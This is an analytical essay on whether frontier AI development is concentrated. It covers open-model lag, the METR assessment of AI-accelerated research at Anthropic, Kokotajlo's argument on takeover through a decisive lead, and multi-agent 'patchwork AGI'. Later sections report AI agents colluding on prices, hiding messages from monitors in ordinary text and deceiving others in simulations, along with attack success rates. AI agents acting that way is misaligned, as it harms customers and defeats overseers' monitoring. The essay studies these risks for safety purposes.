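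The measured gap depends even more on the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis moved to a version of its index that relies mostly on private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. Developers can't prepare for questions they haven't seen, so the older version may have made open-weight models look closer to the best closed ones than they were. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had a similar suspicion about the index, though he expects open models to stay close in coding.

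A follower can also catch up in one skill and not in another. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled the best American models on important benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But those benchmarks didn't measure dangerous cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI still found a lag of six to seven months in October.

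All these estimates measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now, not how long the followers will need to catch up. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the time needed to catch up is a forecast and so more uncertain. Once a model has been matched, though, the time is known. An open-weight model matched Claude Fable 5.1's score 64 days after its September 1 release, but nobody yet knows how long that will take for Fable 5.2.

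It is unclear whether open models' lag behind closed ones is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and tests each era's models on its own benchmarks. Each era begins with a large advance by a closed model, and other developers then work out how it was done. By the paper's count, open models have taken half as long to catch up in each new era. But that trend rests on three cases, and catching up with the first model of an era is easier than catching up with the latest one. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Mozilla finds that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates open models would take the lead in about eleven months, which seems implausible and is a good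 reason to distrust trends fitted to so little data.

### Models that developers hold back

Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it almost four months later, in April 2025. That delay is as long as the lag Epoch AI measures.

The measured lag between a leader and a follower is accurate only if both wait equally long to release a finished model. Suppose a leader finishes a model four months before selling it, a follower finishes one a month before publishing it, and the measured lag is three months. The true lag is then six months, because the leader waited three months longer. Followers probably wait less, since a model that is already behind loses value quickly, but they do wait. For example, Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro ready for outside testing at least eight days before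 it published the weights.

Developers announce some models without releasing them to the general public. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled a frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing, whose partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic described this as a responsible preview, but Pouladian (2026) argues in *The Compute Confession* that the main reason for limiting access was a shortage of hardware to run the model for everyone. Epoch AI's data also list an AI "co-mathematician" that Google DeepMind announced in May 2026 but did not release.

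Holding a model back also lengthens the lead, since rivals can't study its answers or train on them. The measured lag is probably a minimum for how far ahead the leading companies are, and nobody outside them knows how much larger the actual lead is.

### What spreads capability

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute have stayed so close to them. These companies can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. The essay argues that they are unlikely to be inventing methods faster than the leaders, because testing ideas also takes compute. Companies with plenty of compute introduced most of the important ideas, including reasoning models.

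AI developers can often copy each other's methods quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, and some used several times less compute. Methods spread through published papers, open weights, gossip among researchers, and people changing jobs. Sometimes just knowing that something can be done is enough. But the leaders can copy too, and they can pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at China's DeepSeek, so talent also flows toward the leaders.

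Training on a rival's outputs helps followers more than leaders. According to Anthropic, MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that these might contain 100 billion tokens, or pieces of words, and 4 billion can be enough to pass on much of a model's reasoning ability. The method works less well for smaller models. DeepSeek's R1 scored 80 percent on a mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's answers scored 73 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29 percent. Epoch AI guesses that a follower training this way needs several times less compute, but not ten times less.

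### What holds it back

A trailing company that fully understood a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. It would also need the hardware. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and differences in revenue are likely to keep the gap wide. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualized revenue of $105 billion, according to Epoch AI (2026). The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as those two.

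American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, and China's own chip industry is behind. Some companies get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. Epoch AI thinks the gap in compute is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but finds later years harder to predict. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

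Secrecy slows copying too, even among companies that publish their weights. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none came with the full information about training data that a strict definition of open source requires. Companies also change their minds about openness. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has been moving toward them. If the best open-weight developer kept its weights private, the measured lag would grow even though no developer had become less capable.

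### Development, provision and control

Frontier AI development is concentrated in a few companies. Three have the top models, and perhaps five have the compute to compete with them. Development is even more concentrated by country, since all five are American and most of the strongest followers are Chinese. But no developer is known to be far ahead. The top three are a few points apart and trade places within weeks, and the best follower is at least three months behind the best public model.

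The supply of AI models looks concentrated or dispersed depending on the measure. OpenAI and Anthropic take in most of the revenue in any comparison with their Chinese rivals. But on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's figures probably overstate the share of open-weight models in the whole market, because its customers are unusually willing to switch models and most people who use Claude don't go through it.

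There are no comparable figures for control. In Mozilla's survey of software developers, half used both open and closed models. People who can switch to a downloadable model a few months behind the best have some protection if a company withdraws its service or changes its terms, but they still need hardware, and the biggest cloud companies own most of it.

AI development at the end of 2026 falls between concentrated and distributed, because there are only a few leaders and none is far ahead of the others. This could change if AI that does research turns a lead of weeks into a much longer one. It could also change if the leaders stop publishing their ideas and releasing their models, depending on how much the followers rely on them.

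## Whether automated AI research turns a small lead into a large one

A developer can use its best AI to help build the next one. If better AI does this job better, whoever is ahead may also improve faster, and a lead of weeks could grow without a breakthrough. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, treat using AI to improve AI as one of several routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. They note that algorithms have improved largely through many small changes, which is work AI can already help with. AI plausibly also improves its successors by writing and selecting their training data.

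Whether the leader pulls away depends on how much of the extra speed its rivals get as well.

### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose a follower needs L months to reach the leader's present capability, and capability doubles every d months. The leader's capability is then 2^(L/d) times the follower's. The middle column of the table gives this factor for a lead of three months.

| Capability doubles every | Factor if the lead stays at three months | Lead if the factor stays at 1.4 |
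|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 3 months |
| 3 months | 2 | 6 weeks |
| 1 month | 8 | 2 weeks |

The lead may not stay at three months, though. Suppose everyone's research becomes six times faster on the same day, so that capability doubles every month instead of every six months. The leader is still ahead by a factor of 1.4, but the follower can now reach the leader's present level in two weeks instead of three months.

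A speed-up is likely to work this way if it comes from something everyone gets at once, such as a published method or a model that anyone can pay to use. If each developer speeds up only when its own AI becomes good enough, the follower goes through the same stages as the leader, three months later. The lead then stays at three months, but the factor rises to 8. If the follower never gets the speed-up, the lead grows in months as well. For example, if the leader makes two years of ordinary progress every year and the follower makes one, the lead grows by a year every year.

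### Kokotajlo's argument about gradual takeoffs

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). He later found a mistake in the argument, and *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains the mistake and gives an improved version.

By a gradual takeoff he meant something like the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought it plausible that a 30-year lead in technology has been enough to dominate the world since the industrial revolution began, though not for much of history before that. If the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, it would be three years in a takeoff 10 times as fast and about four months in one 100 times as fast. Leads of that length are fairly common, so a company that started the takeoff with one and kept it for a few years could become able to take over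 the world.

Kokotajlo thought an AI company that was ahead had a reasonable chance of keeping its lead. It could keep its discoveries secret, attract talent and investment because everyone knew it was winning, and lobby for rules that held back competitors. But spies and departing staff would leak its ideas, and it might run short of money if it sold none of its innovations. He suggested that nobody came to dominate the world during the industrial revolution because rivals had decades to steal ideas from a whole economy. An AI company, by contrast, might have to keep its secrets for only a few years.

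His mistake was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a company needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. He compares developers to two identical cars speeding up as they join a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90 percent of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, representing discoveries that everyone can use, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

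Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. Two companies each gain 10 ideas a year, and the leader is 30 ideas ahead, which is a three-year lead. Progress then becomes ten times faster, so the leader gains 100 ideas a year, of which 90 are public. The follower gains those 90 even if it discovers nothing itself, so the lead grows by only 10 ideas a year. After three years the leader is 60 ideas ahead, which the follower could make up in eight months at 90 ideas a year.

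Under Kokotajlo's rule, domination required a 30-year lead at the old pace, or 300 ideas, so the leader in this example is still far short. He nevertheless continued to think that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have a large enough lead. With the same numbers, such a company would be 120 ideas ahead after three years and would need nine years to reach 300. If progress sped up a hundredfold instead of tenfold, it would need less than a year. His guess therefore looks more plausible for the fastest of the takeoffs he considered.

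A reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". The objection is a serious problem for the retraction wherever developers rely mainly on their own AI. In that case, the leader's advantage in ideas grows even though its lead in time doesn't, and a three-month lead can go from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 8. Another reader suggested that leaks and spying might not speed up as much as research does, so a company could build up more secrets before losing them. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but didn't know if it would be enough.

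Paul Christiano accepts that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo replies that a company wouldn't have to fight its government if it could gain control of it, for example by lobbying with the help of AI.

### Whether research speeds itself up

How large the factor becomes depends on whether the acceleration continues. In a *software-only intelligence explosion*, AI would improve AI software faster and faster without more chips. Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling its capability doubles the amount of research done each month. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The condition for an explosion is then that each doubling of the total research effort so far more than doubles capability.

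Suppose the first doubling of capability takes six months. If each doubling of total effort yields two doublings of capability, every doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before. Five doublings then take 17 months, compared with 30 months at a constant pace. If each doubling of total effort yields only half a doubling of capability, every doubling takes twice as long as the last, and five doublings take more than 15 years.

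The effect on leads is just as large. Suppose a follower is three months behind the leader on the same path. If each doubling of effort doubles capability twice, the leader starts out 1.3 times as capable as the follower and is 3.3 times as capable once its own capability has doubled five times. If each doubling of effort yields only half a doubling of capability, the leader's advantage has fallen below 2 percent by that point. So if research runs into diminishing returns, a follower can become nearly as capable as the leader while remaining three months behind.

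Mathematically, the explosive version makes capability infinite after about 20 months. Genewein and colleagues call this growth hyperbolic because the growth rate increases as the quantity grows. They note that in real systems something usually slows the growth well before it becomes infinite, making the curve S-shaped. Nobody knows when AI research would slow down in this way.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, estimates how fast research effort could grow. The cost of running a model of a given ability had been falling about tenfold a year, and the computing hardware available to run models had been growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of AI systems doing research grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent. If AI and people contributed equally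 at the start of a year, total research effort would be about 13 times as large by the end.

But much of this growth comes from hardware. The factor of 2.5 is entirely hardware, and the factor of ten partly reflects larger training runs. A software-only explosion would have neither the hardware growth nor the larger training runs. The estimate also covers research in general. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to speed up most in fields that need only reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and less in fields with slow or expensive experiments. AI research is somewhere in between, because its experiments run on computers but large ones need a great deal of computing power.

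### Experiments need compute

The main objection to a software-only explosion is that AI researchers can't simply think their way to better AI. They have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses this formula:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With the same compute, ten times as much labor gives about 3.5 times the progress, and a hundred times as much gives less than 13 times. Ten times as much labor and compute together gives ten times the progress.

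Even this formula is fairly generous, because it lets labor make up for any shortage of compute. With a strict bottleneck, extra labor would add nothing once the chips were fully used. Cleverer researchers might get around this by designing smaller experiments or choosing better ones, but they would still eventually need to test whether an idea works at full scale.

It is also unclear how much faster coding increases a researcher's overall output. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, used this figure to calculate the effect on output. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output in every standard model Kwa tried. AI progress should increase by less than that, because it also needs compute.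 One reader noted in a discussion with Kwa that the extra code might just let a company test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

A compute bottleneck would make leads depend more on chips and less on who has the best AI. Among the five developers that Epoch AI compared at the end of 2025, the one with the most compute had no more than three times as much as the one with the least. Under Greenblatt's formula, a developer with three times the compute and the same labor would make about 1.6 times the software progress. The advantage would be larger if AI did much of the labor, because the extra compute could also run more AI workers.

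### What METR saw at Anthropic

The best evidence on this question comes from a single company. From August to October 2026, a team from METR spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys, training compute and the performance of unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the work.

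METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores on that index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Well-specified tasks also don't test everything a researcher does, such as deciding which problems are worth working on.

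In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed the removals, which included its reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause and Anthropic's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

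Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a small piece of evidence about leads, because Anthropic believes it knows things about speeding up research that at least some rivals don't, and it is keeping them secret, as the leader does in Kokotajlo's model.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of overall progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Models improve through both more training compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, a gain of two to three times requires four to nine times the labor. Cotra raises this to roughly ten,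 since faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, warns that the estimate is very uncertain.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Tadepalli objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that compute for experiments could explain a large part of it. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. When that compute is counted separately, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

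The disagreement is partly about how to divide credit between AI and compute, because Anthropic may have wanted the extra compute only because AI had made it worth having. The answer matters to rivals because a rich competitor can buy more compute for experiments but can't buy a model that Anthropic keeps to itself.

It is also unclear whether the trend has become steeper or has jumped once. A single jump would give a developer a fixed head start, while a steeper trend would keep adding to the lead for as long as rivals didn't share it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), observes that the public models alone fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and an unchanged pace otherwise. Adding the unreleased models makes this hard to believe. Epoch AI allowed for a similar possibility when it tested whether AI capabilities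 had accelerated. One of its fitted curves gave reasoning models their own line, so that their arrival could raise scores all at once, steepen the trend, or both.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra explains it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it sees or expects capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. AI's work must also be a plausible cause of the speedup.

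In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in a private version, which METR read, was just under two, and the company considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

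On November 10, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and the models it expects to build, not on anything it had seen its current models do. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it wasn't certain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

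The announcement is therefore a forecast by people with unusually good information. It adds little to METR's evidence about what has already happened. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to take the subject seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve itself, and that it will lose to its rivals if it can't do this. Anthropic would have less reason to worry about losing if it expected to be the only company with this ability for years.

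### Whether rivals are speeding up too

METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so there is no comparable figure for OpenAI or Google. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's rivals may be speeding up less, but the lower figure doesn't measure their pace because it includes Anthropic's models too. METR offered two other explanations, according to Bot Mutiny. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

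The public rankings suggest that rivals have shared much of the speed-up. If Anthropic and OpenAI had been level in October 2025 and only Anthropic had then doubled its pace, OpenAI would have been about a year behind after a year. But their best public models are a few points apart on Artificial Analysis's index. METR used a different index, but a year's gap should show up on either. OpenAI has probably sped up as well, unless Anthropic started well behind or its largest gains are in models it hasn't released.

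Some weaker evidence points the same way. Mowshowitz finds METR's conclusion consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI have been saying about their own research. OpenAI's AI has also done difficult research in mathematics, proving that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up. Skill at mathematics doesn't guarantee skill at AI research, but both use long chains of reasoning that a computer can check or test.

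Followers can also do research with models that other companies sell. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that public models' abilities useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. As long as the leaders keep selling models close to their best, some of the speed-up reaches everyone who can pay. But followers can't use those models on the same scale as the leaders. Peter Wildeford (quoted by Mowshowitz) guesses that AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders do.

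If the leaders stopped selling their best models, followers would have to work with older ones. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much this would slow them down. METR randomly assigned people to use one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

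If that held for all research labor, Greenblatt's formula would make the company with the newer model about 1.4 times as fast at improving software, given equal compute. It would gain between four and five months on the follower every year, so a three-month lead would take about two years to become a one-year lead. The evidence comes from a pilot with a single task, and later generations of models could differ by more. The calculation also leaves out progress from larger training runs, which a follower with enough money could also make. Still, a lead that grows this slowly would leave rivals time to respond, unless capability was by then doubling every month or two, which would make even a lead of a few months enormous.

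## General capability from many AI systems working together

"Distributed" can also describe capability, separately from how many organizations develop AI. Capability is distributed if a group of AI systems has it together and no single system has all of it.

### Ten thousand agents with one owner

OpenAI's proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up is a good test of the distinction. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company used groups of agents (AI systems that can take actions such as running code) to find it. Staff asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents first settled a similar question about fluids without internal friction, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents over from other problems, gave them this result, and passed the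 most useful insights between groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

The work involved thousands of systems, but one company trained the model behind all of them, chose the problems, decided which hints to pass on and could have stopped the run at any time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that the model was not available to the public, so outsiders couldn't have repeated the work. Money was less of an obstacle, since OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

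A rival team of two people used models from two competing developers. Willison (2026), in a post also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked on related problems for almost a year, heavily using both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI recognizes that they were first to solve one of these problems.

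OpenAI gave no comparison with a smaller group of agents, so it is unclear how much it gained from using so many. While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages, or roughly 270 each, and produced about 48,000 output tokens per message. This suggests that they mostly worked independently and communicated occasionally.

How much a group of agents can gain depends on how much of the work its members can do in parallel. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, 10,000 agents can finish it at most 10 times as fast as one. If only a thousandth does, they can finish it about 900 times as fast. Looking for a proof suits a large group because different agents can try different approaches. Genewein and colleagues observe that today's groups often gain from this kind of parallel work rather than from real specialization, since the "specialists" are usually one general model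 with different instructions. They leave open whether such similar agents can achieve what a team of people with different expertise can.

### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler gave the best-known account of how general ability could exist without a general agent, under the name Comprehensive AI Services. A service performs a task that someone wants done, such as translating a document or designing a machine part. Drexler expects AI to take over more and more tasks, including those that make up AI research, until it can build new services on request. He wrote in the slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) that "automated service development is general intelligence", because the whole collection can then do anything a general agent could do, even if each service in it is narrow.

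Drexler thought this would be safer than a general agent because services can be bounded. A superintelligent translator might know more about chemistry, history and psychology than any person, since all of that helps with difficult texts. But each of its jobs starts with a text and ends with a translation. If developers train it to translate well with little computation, plans that extend beyond the document would only be a waste. The translator doesn't have to improve itself either, because a separate development process can build the next version, using data from every copy in service, and test it before release.

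Drexler concluded that there would be little reason to build a general agent that rewrites itself, because services would already offer everything such an agent could. He didn't think services were safe in themselves, because people could use them to do harm or to build a dangerous agent. He also wanted more research on how to stop a system of services from starting to behave like an agent.

All of this holds whether thousands of firms each offer a few of the services or one company offers all of them.

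### General models or many specialists

Drexler wrote just before large language models took off and expected specialized systems to provide specialized services. Instead, general models took over much of this work, mainly because of cost. If training a good system from scratch costs $1 billion per task, covering 100 tasks costs $100 billion. If a general model costs $10 billion and adapting it costs $10 million per task, the total is $11 billion. The $10 billion upfront cost also keeps small companies out, so an economy with a vast number of AI services may still depend on a few developers.

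Drexler's account allows for this, since a general model can fill a narrow role, but his safety argument becomes weaker. A model trained only to translate may be unable to do much else, whereas a general model working as a translator can still write code and make plans. Its training, its instructions and the permissions its operator gives it keep it to its task, and any of these can fail.

Cost is another argument for specialists. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a frontier model is far too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. The paper adds that even if frontier models became much cheaper, a model made for one task might still cost slightly less to run. Agents also specialize through the software around the model, which determines what tools they have and what steps they follow.

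Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the stronger claim that a group of specialists learns more from the same data than a general model does. If a general model trains on N examples of a problem that varies in D independent ways, its error shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/D). If the problem divides into K separate tasks, each varying in at most d ways, and a router sends every request to the right specialist, the specialists' error shrinks roughly in proportion to K × N^(−1/d). With a million examples, ten tasks, D = 12 and d = 3, these formulas give about 0.32 for the general model and 0.10 for the specialists. But with a hundred tasks, the specialists' figure rises to 1.0, which is worse than the general model's.

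The formulas leave out constant factors, so the exact figures mean little. More importantly, the comparison assumes a perfect router and a general model that can't take advantage of how the problem divides up. The proof therefore assumes much of what is in dispute, because in practice the appeal of general models is that what they learn from one task helps with others.

Cost is the better argument for specialized systems, and it applies mainly to routine work. A company that has to read a million invoices has good reason to use something cheaper than a general model. But when OpenAI wanted to solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics, it used thousands of copies of its best general model. Both kinds of system will probably remain in use, with general models doing the hardest work.

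### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think general ability could first appear in a group of agents that nobody planned as a whole. In this *patchwork AGI*, each agent supplies abilities that others lack.

Their example is a financial report. Agent A receives the request and divides up the work. It asks agent B, which can search the web, to find market news and company filings. Agent C, which is good at reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyze trends. Agent A then summarizes the results in a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

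Four agents with fixed roles are still a long way from general intelligence. To be general, a group would have to find help with tasks that nobody had foreseen. Tomašev and colleagues think this could be made possible by shared protocols such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents communicate with one another. An agent that lacked a skill could look for another agent that had it and delegate the task, or pay for the skill in a market. Some of the sellers might be people, so a group of agents could hire someone for physical work and still set all the goals itself.

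The cost of connecting agents would affect how quickly this happened. The network will remain sparse if that cost stays high, as the cost of reorganizing factories did during electrification. But if common standards bring the cost close to zero, the network might grow faster than anyone can develop safeguards.

The financial example is dated, because a single leading agent can now search, read filings and run code. As individual agents become more general, they leave fewer gaps for a patchwork to fill, and a frontier developer's model may well become generally capable before any patchwork does. But the idea would still apply after the first AGI, because a group of very capable agents could also do things that none of its members can. Genewein and colleagues consider this one of the main routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. They suggest that the group might be a fully automated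 corporation whose chief executive can talk to every employee directly, which would remove much of the need for middle managers. Or it might be a market in which prices coordinate agents that have never dealt with one another.

Central coordination would favor concentrated development. If the best groups are copies of one model following a single plan, a developer with three times the chips can run roughly three times as many agents. Many firms can contribute something useful, however, if the best groups are markets of specialists.

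There might be no clear point at which a patchwork becomes generally capable. A developer can test whether a new model has crossed some threshold before releasing it, but nobody releases a patchwork as a whole, so there is no equivalent point at which to test it. Agents A to D could each pass a safety test and still have a dangerous ability together once someone connected them. That ability could build up slowly as the agents gained skills, or appear suddenly when someone introduced a better way of assigning tasks. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups that routinely solve problems in many fields that their members can't solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. This requires records of the traffic between agents that belong to different companies.

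### Why aligned agents can form a harmful group

Even if every agent does what its owner wants, the group may do something that almost nobody wants. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them $10, to 100 customers a day who will each pay up to $20. Each shop has an agent instructed to set the price that earns the most. If both agents charge $20, they split the customers and each earns $500 a day. An agent that cuts its price to $19 wins all the customers and earns $900 that day, but if its rival then drops its price almost to $10, neither earns much afterwards. Each agent would earn $1,000 over two days at $20, so an agent that expects retaliation does better by keeping its price there. Customers then pay twice what the product costs the shops, even though the agents have never exchanged a message and each is aligned with its owner.

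Tomašev and colleagues note that pricing algorithms can learn this kind of collusion just by watching the market. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, cite experiments in which agents based on language models divided a market's products among themselves without being told to. They also warn that agents can hide messages in ordinary-looking prices or product descriptions, so even a complete record of what the agents wrote might not reveal the collusion.

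Drexler expected collusion among AI systems to be easy to disrupt. Someone who needs advice can ask several different systems, reward some for finding flaws in the others' answers, and give them no memory of earlier rounds. This should work reasonably well for a person who controls the whole arrangement. But in a market, the same sellers meet every day and remember what happened, which keeps the $20 price stable.

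Agents can also do harm by getting in one another's way. Suppose thousands of agents add summaries to a database that they all search. Each summary saves its author some work, but the near-duplicates make searching slower and less accurate for everyone. Or many trading agents might each have a sensible rule to sell when prices fall sharply. If they all follow it at once, their sales push prices down further and trigger more sales.

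It can also be hard to say who is responsible for a mistake. Suppose agent C in the financial example misreads a figure in thousands as millions. Agent D calculates correctly from that number, and agent A puts the result into a confident summary. If the four agents have different owners, A's owner never saw the filing, D's owner did the calculation it was paid for, and C's owner sold a document-reading service, not investment advice. Investigators would need a record of every step to find the mistake before a court could consider who should pay for it.

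### Experiments with groups of agents

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 put agents into more realistic settings, and Ruan (2026) summarizes some of them in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*. In *La Serenissima*, a simulated economy, 31.4 percent of the agents began to deceive others during crises. Nothing explicitly rewarded deception, but the deceivers gained wealth more than three times as fast as honest agents. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make working agents fail, and wrote up sixteen case studies. They traced the failures to combining a language model with lasting memory, tools and the authority to act for someone, rather than to defects in the models themselves. In the Agent Security Bench, attacks that combined several methods succeeded 84.3 percent of the time on average across ten kinds of work.

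These results show that such failures are possible, but not how common they would be in ordinary use. The designers of a simulation decide how severe its crises are, and researchers who try to break a system report the cases where they succeed. The security benchmark is mostly indirect evidence about groups, relevant because a hijacked agent can mislead the agents that rely on it. Ruan's foundation is also developing a blockchain for governing agents, which gives it a reason to emphasize what goes wrong without one.

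There is much less evidence that a group of AI systems can develop general ability without anyone planning it. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted more than 770,000 registered agents, but only about 91,000 were active during the first three weeks that researchers analyzed. Many agents in one place aren't necessarily accomplishing anything together. The clearest success of a large group so far is OpenAI's, and OpenAI's staff directed that group closely.

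### Four layers of defense, and who could impose them

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection. They say much more about the measures than about who would enforce them, so the last column of the table lists the most plausible enforcers.

| Layer | Examples | Who could impose it on agents with different owners |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Verified identities, deposits that a misbehaving agent loses, automatic halts | The operator of a marketplace, for agents that trade there |
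| Safety of each agent | Resistance to attacks, a reliable way to interrupt the agent | Developers, for their own models; marketplaces, as a condition of entry |
| Monitoring | Tracking of traffic between agents, independent human inspectors | Marketplaces, or inspectors with access to several companies' records |
| Regulation | Liability, compulsory insurance, limits on how much computing power a group can gather | Governments, within their borders |

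Several layers help most if they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers misses one dangerous event in ten, and the misses are independent, all four miss only one in 10,000. If they all miss the same events, together they still miss one in ten. That could happen if the agents and the systems that monitor them run on the same model.

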